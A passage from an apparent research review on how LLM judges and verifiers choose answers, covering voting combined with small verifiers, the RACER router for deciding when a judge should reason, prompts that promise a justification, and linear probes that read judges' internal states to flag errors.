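| QwQ-32B, untrained | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

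The MATH tests used 128 problems, so even the gain of 5.4% is at most seven problems. Verification helped most on hard problems, where the most common answer is often wrong. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and rationales became the better use of computation only beyond that point. Training the verifier made each rationale more useful and cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of up to 16. Singhi and colleagues estimate that, for a computation budget *C*, the best number of solutions grows as *C*<sup>0.57</sup> and the best number of rationales per solution as *C*<sup>0.39</sup>. With ten times the computation, a system should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and write about 2.5 times as many rationales for each.

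This comparison has no bare verifier. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, added one, a number-only verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, and compared it with Heimdall. Used alone, it was a poor way to choose among 32 solutions, because one confident mistake can win. It worked much better in combination with voting:

| Method of choosing | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science) |
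|---|---|---|
| A single solution | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Most common answer | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Highest score | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Highest total score per answer | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Average score, less a penalty for rare answers | 69.1% | 65.6% |

The last method adapts a rule from Shi and Jin. For an answer that *n* of the *N* solutions reach, it computes

average score − 0.5 · ln *N* / (*n* + 1)

Suppose one of 32 solutions gives an answer that scores 0.95, and 12 others agree on a different answer with an average score of 0.70. Choosing by highest score would select the lone answer. The penalty lowers the lone answer's score to 0.08 and the shared answer's to 0.57, so the shared answer wins.

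Generating 32 solutions took 24 minutes, and scoring them with the small verifier took 1.7 seconds. Heimdall took another 57 minutes to write two rationales for each solution. At equal running times, the small verifier combined with voting beat Heimdall by up to 15.3% when the budget was under 22.5 minutes per problem. With larger budgets, extra solutions helped little and Heimdall did better.

The two verifiers also differ greatly in size, so comparing them directly exaggerates how much computation the rationale requires. With one rationale per solution, Heimdall needed about 76 times as many arithmetic operations as the small verifier, but it also has about 21 times as many parameters. If computation grows in proportion to size, the rationale itself accounts for a factor of three or four. Writing the rationale increases running time by a larger factor. Montgomery and colleagues didn't test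 a number-only verifier as large as Heimdall, which might have relied less on voting.

Voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two proofs of the same theorem rarely have the same text, so there is no majority to count, and a bare verifier would have to choose by its scores alone. That method scored almost 6 points below voting on AIME 2025.

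## Can accuracy be recovered without written reasons on every case?

When there is no majority answer to use instead, a verdict given without reasons has to be accurate on its own. A user can recover some of the lost accuracy with little extra effort by taking the mean of the judge's score distribution or by adding solved examples or a rubric to the prompt. Averaging a score given without reasons with a reasoned one also helps, but the judge still has to reason about every case. To avoid this, researchers have tried having the judge reason about only some cases, asking it for reasons after the verdict, and reading its internal state instead of its output.

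### Reasoning only where it pays

The thinking and non-thinking judges in *Reasoning Is Not Free* often reached the same verdict, making the thinking unnecessary in those cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a router, called RACER, to choose the mode for each case. The non-thinking mode in their study still writes a short explanation, so RACER reduces the use of long reasoning but doesn't eliminate written reasons.

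To get training data, they ran each Qwen3 judge in both modes on about 40,000 labelled pairs of answers. They recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. The router is a small neural network. Its input comes from a separate embedding model, which turns the question and the two answers into lists of numbers. If *z* is a case, *a* the chosen mode, *r* is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the cost as a multiple of the non-thinking cost, the basic problem is

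maximise E[*r*(*z*, *a*)] subject to E[*c*(*z*, *a*)] ≤ *C*

where *C* is the budget. Training enforces the budget by putting a price λ on cost, which rises while the router overspends and falls when there is budget to spare. Thinking is then worthwhile when

*P*(right with thinking) − *P*(right without) > λ · (extra cost)

Suppose λ is 0.02 and thinking uses 5 more units. Thinking then has to raise the chance of a correct verdict by at least 10 percentage points. The router should choose it for a case where it would raise that chance from 60% to 85%, but not where it would raise it from 90% to 95%.

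These averages assume that future cases will resemble the training cases. RACER instead optimises for the worst mix of cases within a set distance of the training data. In practice, this means giving the training cases unequal weights:

weight for accuracy ∝ e<sup>(*r̄* − *r*)/τ</sup>

weight for cost ∝ e<sup>(*c* − *c̄*)/τ</sup>

Here *r̄* and *c̄* are averages, and a smaller τ gives stronger protection. Training gives more weight to wrong verdicts when the router learns to be accurate, and to expensive cases when it learns to stay within budget. With τ = 1, a wrong verdict counts *e* (about 2.7) times as much as a right one.

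Protecting accuracy gave the best results when the new cases needed less reasoning than the training cases. When they needed more, protecting the budget kept reasoning within the limit but lowered accuracy. An operator choosing between the two protections therefore has to guess whether new cases will need more or less reasoning. Zhang and colleagues switched the budget protection off in the main benchmark tests, so those tests don't show whether it works on realistic data.

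The table gives accuracy in per cent and cost for the three Qwen3 judges, averaged over RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. All routers had a budget of 4. The three comparison methods are earlier ones, and the simplest, KNN, looks up the most similar training cases.

| Method | Accuracy, 1.7B | Accuracy, 4B | Accuracy, 8B | Cost, 1.7B | Cost, 4B | Cost, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never think | 70.0 | 82.0 | 82.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
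| RouterBench-KNN | 71.3 | 84.1 | 86.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| RouteLLM-MF | 69.4 | 84.7 | 88.2 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| M-IRT | 71.6 | 84.3 | 88.9 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| RACER | 72.2 | 85.8 | 90.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Always think | 78.4 | 86.5 | 87.9 | 19.1 | 6.3 | 6.4 |

RACER was the most accurate router at every judge size, but its cost was higher than M-IRT's each time. The fairest comparison is with RouteLLM-MF on the 4-billion-parameter judge, where both had a cost of 3.4 and RACER was 1.1 points more accurate. In another test in the paper, RACER scored 86.7% with the same judge and budget, 0.9 points above its score in the table, so a one-point lead may not be meaningful.

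Choosing at random which cases the judge thinks about, on the same budget as RACER, would give roughly 71.2%, 84.0% and 85.3% for the three judges. RACER's advantage over random choice is about one point for the smallest judge and nearly five for the largest. The smallest judge thinks at such length that the budget covers only around one case in seven, so it misses most of the possible gain. For the largest judge, RACER was more accurate than thinking on every case. This is possible because thinking sometimes turns a right verdict into a wrong one, though the first and last rows come from a separate analysis that may have averaged the benchmarks differently.

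The compute figures also leave out the 4-billion-parameter embedding model, which has to process every case. Asking the judge itself whether it needs to think doesn't work, though it would be simpler, because the Qwen3 judges answered yes in more than 99.5% of cases.

RACER uses labels to learn where thinking is worthwhile, rather than recovering information hidden in a verdict given without thinking. What it learned carried over to benchmarks outside its training data. This transfer may depend on what the training data covered, since half of it was mathematics and code, the subjects in which these judges gained most from thinking.

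### Promising reasons after the answer

Asking a model to justify its verdict can change the verdict even when the justification comes afterwards, because the model reads the request before it answers. *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) compared a prompt ending that told the model to state its final answer immediately with one that added "and justify your answer". The user can stop the model as soon as it has answered, so it doesn't have to generate the justification. The median number of tokens up to the end of the answer was 10.5 without the added request and 10.9 with it, which leaves no room for reasoning before the answer.

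Across 13 models and nine benchmarks, the promise of a justification raised accuracy in 99 of 117 combinations. The average relative gain was 15.6%, but very low starting scores inflate this figure. On one mathematics competition, for example, Llama-3.1-8B went from 1.44% to 2.88%, a relative gain of 100%.

Thinking is a better yardstick for how much the promise recovers. These are the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, in per cent, with the last column showing how much of the gain from a low level of thinking the promise achieved by itself:

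| Test | Answer only | Justification promised | Low thinking | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 48.9 | 49.9 | 95.0 | 2% |
| Competition mathematics (AMC 8) | 35.1 | 37.3 | 82.8 | 5% |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 54.7 | 59.9 | 78.1 | 22% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 38.2 | 43.6 | 57.5 | 28% |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 60.9 | 70.6 | 85.4 | 40% |

The promise recovered almost none of the lost accuracy in arithmetic, where the model needs to write down its intermediate results. It recovered more on questions that the model can partly answer in a single pass.

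Sin and colleagues suggest that a model computes information for later tokens while producing the current one. If it has to justify its answer next, some of the computation for that justification may already shape the answer. To test whether the justification matters, they asked three small models to follow the answer with a summary or a statement of confidence instead. Asking for a justification gave the best results on all three benchmarks in this test, as their explanation predicts.

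These results are less clear when compared with the same models' answer-only scores. On GPQA, the answer-only score was 33.7%, while promising a summary gave 32.6% and promising a justification gave 35.9%. On MMLU-Pro, the answer-only score was 41.6%, while promising a summary gave 43.5% and promising a justification gave 45.3%, so about half of the gain came without any promise to justify. Some of the effect may come from how the prompt tells the model to reply.

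Sin and colleagues also trained models to write justifications for answers already known to be correct, measuring the model's errors only on the justification. The training beat the prompt alone in about 73% of cases, but in only 18 of 30 cases outside mathematics. Unlike the prompt, the training requires correct answers, and this study used about 3,500.

None of the nine benchmarks tests how well a model judges another model's answer. The closest evidence is an early test by Chiang and Lee, where ChatGPT's coherence scores agreed better with people's when the prompt called for an explanation after the score. This is consistent with the benchmark results, although letting ChatGPT reply in any form produced about half of the gain. The method is easy to try on a judge because it takes only an extra clause in the prompt and an instruction to stop after the verdict.

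### Reading the judge's internal state

A judge's verdict is the last product of a long computation, and the computation may contain information that the verdict leaves out. A linear probe is a simple way to look for it. While the judge processes a case, each layer holds a list of thousands of numbers, *h*. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds them up and turns the total into a probability:

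*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w* · *h* + *b*)</sup>)

Researchers fit the probe's weights *w* and constant *b* on labelled cases, without changing the judge. The labels might record which answer is better or whether the judge's verdict was right. Either way, they give the probe information the judge didn't have. A probe that is more accurate than the verdict could therefore be detecting a judgement the model had already made, or it could have learned from the labels how to judge that particular dataset.

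Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, probed 50 open-weight judges that ruled on pairs of answers without writing anything first. These are average accuracies, in per cent. The second column shows how well a classifier did when it saw only the lengths of the answers:

| Benchmark | Length only | Stated verdict | Both orders averaged | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 90.7 |
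| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77 | 69.0 | 81.5 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 54.8 |

The probe's gain of almost 29 points on RewardBench 2 may come from patterns in the benchmark rather than from information the judge already had but failed to use in its verdicts. The probe learned from human labels on four-fifths of the benchmark's pairs and was tested on the rest, so it could learn any pattern that ran through the whole benchmark. Length is one such pattern, and on RewardBench 2 length alone predicts the labels better than the probe does.

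Mukherjee and Sitaram tested whether the probe relied on length by removing from the model's internal state whatever nine surface features, including length, could predict. On RewardBench 2, the probe then scored only 8.6 points higher than one fitted on shuffled labels, which implies an accuracy of around 59%. This control may be too strict, because it also removes information about quality that correlates with length. Even so, most of the reported gain could come from length.

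The evidence for hidden information is stronger on LLMBar, whose adversarial part pairs a good answer with a worse one that looks more polished. The probe still reached 68.6% there after the same removal, against 50.7% with shuffled labels. On a subset balanced for length, it scored 68.4%, compared with 48.2% for the verdict averaged over both orders. These judges seem to hold information about the better answer that their verdicts don't reflect. A preference for length doesn't simply hide a sound judgement, though, because agreement with people stayed the same when the researchers removed the length bias from the judges' activations.

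On JudgeBench, the probe gained 3.2 points, and averaging the two orders, which requires no labels, gained 2.9. If a judge needs many steps to work out which answer to one of these difficult questions is better, a single pass probably never computes the result, so a probe can't read it.

Mukherjee and Sitaram propose using the length-only score to decide when to use a probe, because that score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the gain across eight benchmarks. They suggest a threshold of about 75%. But a probe that had only learned to use length would produce the same correlation.

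The probes also failed on new benchmarks. One fitted on LLMBar lost 29 points on RewardBench 2. If that loss is relative to the stated verdict, the probe was right only about a third of the time, which is what a rule based on answer length would produce if it favored the wrong length. When each benchmark was held out in turn and the probe was fitted on the others, it beat the verdict on only one of eight. Transferring probes to a new judge worked a little better. A probe fitted on other judges improved on the new judge's verdicts by 8 points on LLMBar, but made no improvement on JudgeBench or RewardBench 2.

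Someone with labels could also use them to train the judge. With 256 human labels, four judges averaged 55.0% accuracy by their stated verdicts, 63.4% with a probe and 72.4% after light fine-tuning. On JudgeBench, neither the probe nor the fine-tuning helped. The probe's advantage is its small size, since the simpler version that Mukherjee and Sitaram used here has about one weight per layer. It also did better than full retraining on a judge with 24 billion parameters, which scored 70.0% originally, 65.9% after retraining and 75.3% with a probe. The researchers hadn't tuned the retraining settings, so a better attempt might have done better than the probe.

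### Probes that look for errors

A probe can also estimate whether a verdict is right without changing it. Radharapu and colleagues trained a probe on labels showing whether each verdict was correct, and it made judges' confidence more realistic on JudgeBench. The probe was applied to the judges' internal state after they had written their reasoning and described their uncertainty, so it adds a confidence estimate to a reasoned verdict but can't replace the reasoning. The method needs about a tenth of the computation of sampling ten verdicts.

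They fitted the probes on one collection of answer pairs and applied them to two other benchmarks. For all six of their main judges, the probe's calibration error was lower than that of stated confidence on JudgeBench and higher on RewardBench. With the Qwen judge, the probe's error was 0.059 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.107 for stated confidence, and 0.106 on RewardBench, compared with 0.027. RewardBench is much easier, and the probes' confidence estimates there were too low, probably because the probes had partly learned how often a judge goes wrong on the harder training cases. This would also explain why the Llama judge's probe was hardly any better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

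*Auditing the Judge* (November 2026) provides a more direct test of what a bare verdict leaves out. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and then judged their own solutions with a "yes" or "no". At the point of the verdict, the researchers recorded both the token-based score and the model's internal activations. They fitted a small neural network to the activations, using labels for whether each solution was correct. Then they supposed that a person could review only 5% of the solutions, and counted how many of the wrong ones each score would send for review:

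| Model | Problems | Token-based score | Probe | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 26.3% | 48.7% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 30.8% | 40.2% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 12.0% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 20.0% | 25.4% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 15.7% | 17.0% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 8.0% | 10.1% | 10% |

The last column depends on the number of errors. Llama got 49.4% of the MATH problems wrong, so reviewing 5% of its solutions can catch at most 5 / 49.4, or about 10%, of its mistakes. The probe reached that limit, so essentially every solution it flagged was wrong. The gains on MATH were therefore small mainly because so few solutions were reviewed, rather than because of the probe.

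What matters to users is how many errors remain among the solutions nobody reviews. If π is the share of all solutions that are wrong, *R* the share of errors caught and *b* the share reviewed, then

remaining error rate = π · (1 − *R*) / (1 − *b*)

For Gemma on GSM8K, π is 6.1%. Reviewing 5% of the solutions leaves an error rate of 4.7% with the token-based score and 3.3% with the probe.

Here the probe does seem to recover information that is missing from the verdict token. For Gemma on MATH, a detector given only seven surface features of the solution, such as its length, had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.82 for the token-based score and 0.91 for the probe. The probe must therefore have used more than surface features. Unlike the token-based score, it needed labels.

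The probe lost this advantage when the dataset changed. When the researchers fitted it on one set of problems and used it on the other, its AUROC fell for every model in both directions, and the token-based score did better in five of six cases. For Llama on MATH, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.60, compared with 0.70 for the token-based score. The models' numerical precision and output limit also differed between the two datasets, so the type of problem may not be the only cause. But an operator who changes the cases would often change such settings too.

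A probe could also select which cases get extra reasoning, as RACER does. The researchers tested this on solving problems, not judging answers, by sending the 10% of GSM8K problems with the lowest scores back for five more attempts and a vote. With Llama, choosing problems with the probe gave 2.2 points more accuracy than choosing at random and 1.2 more than choosing with the token-based score. With Gemma, whose token-based score was already good, the probe and the token-based score gave the same accuracy.
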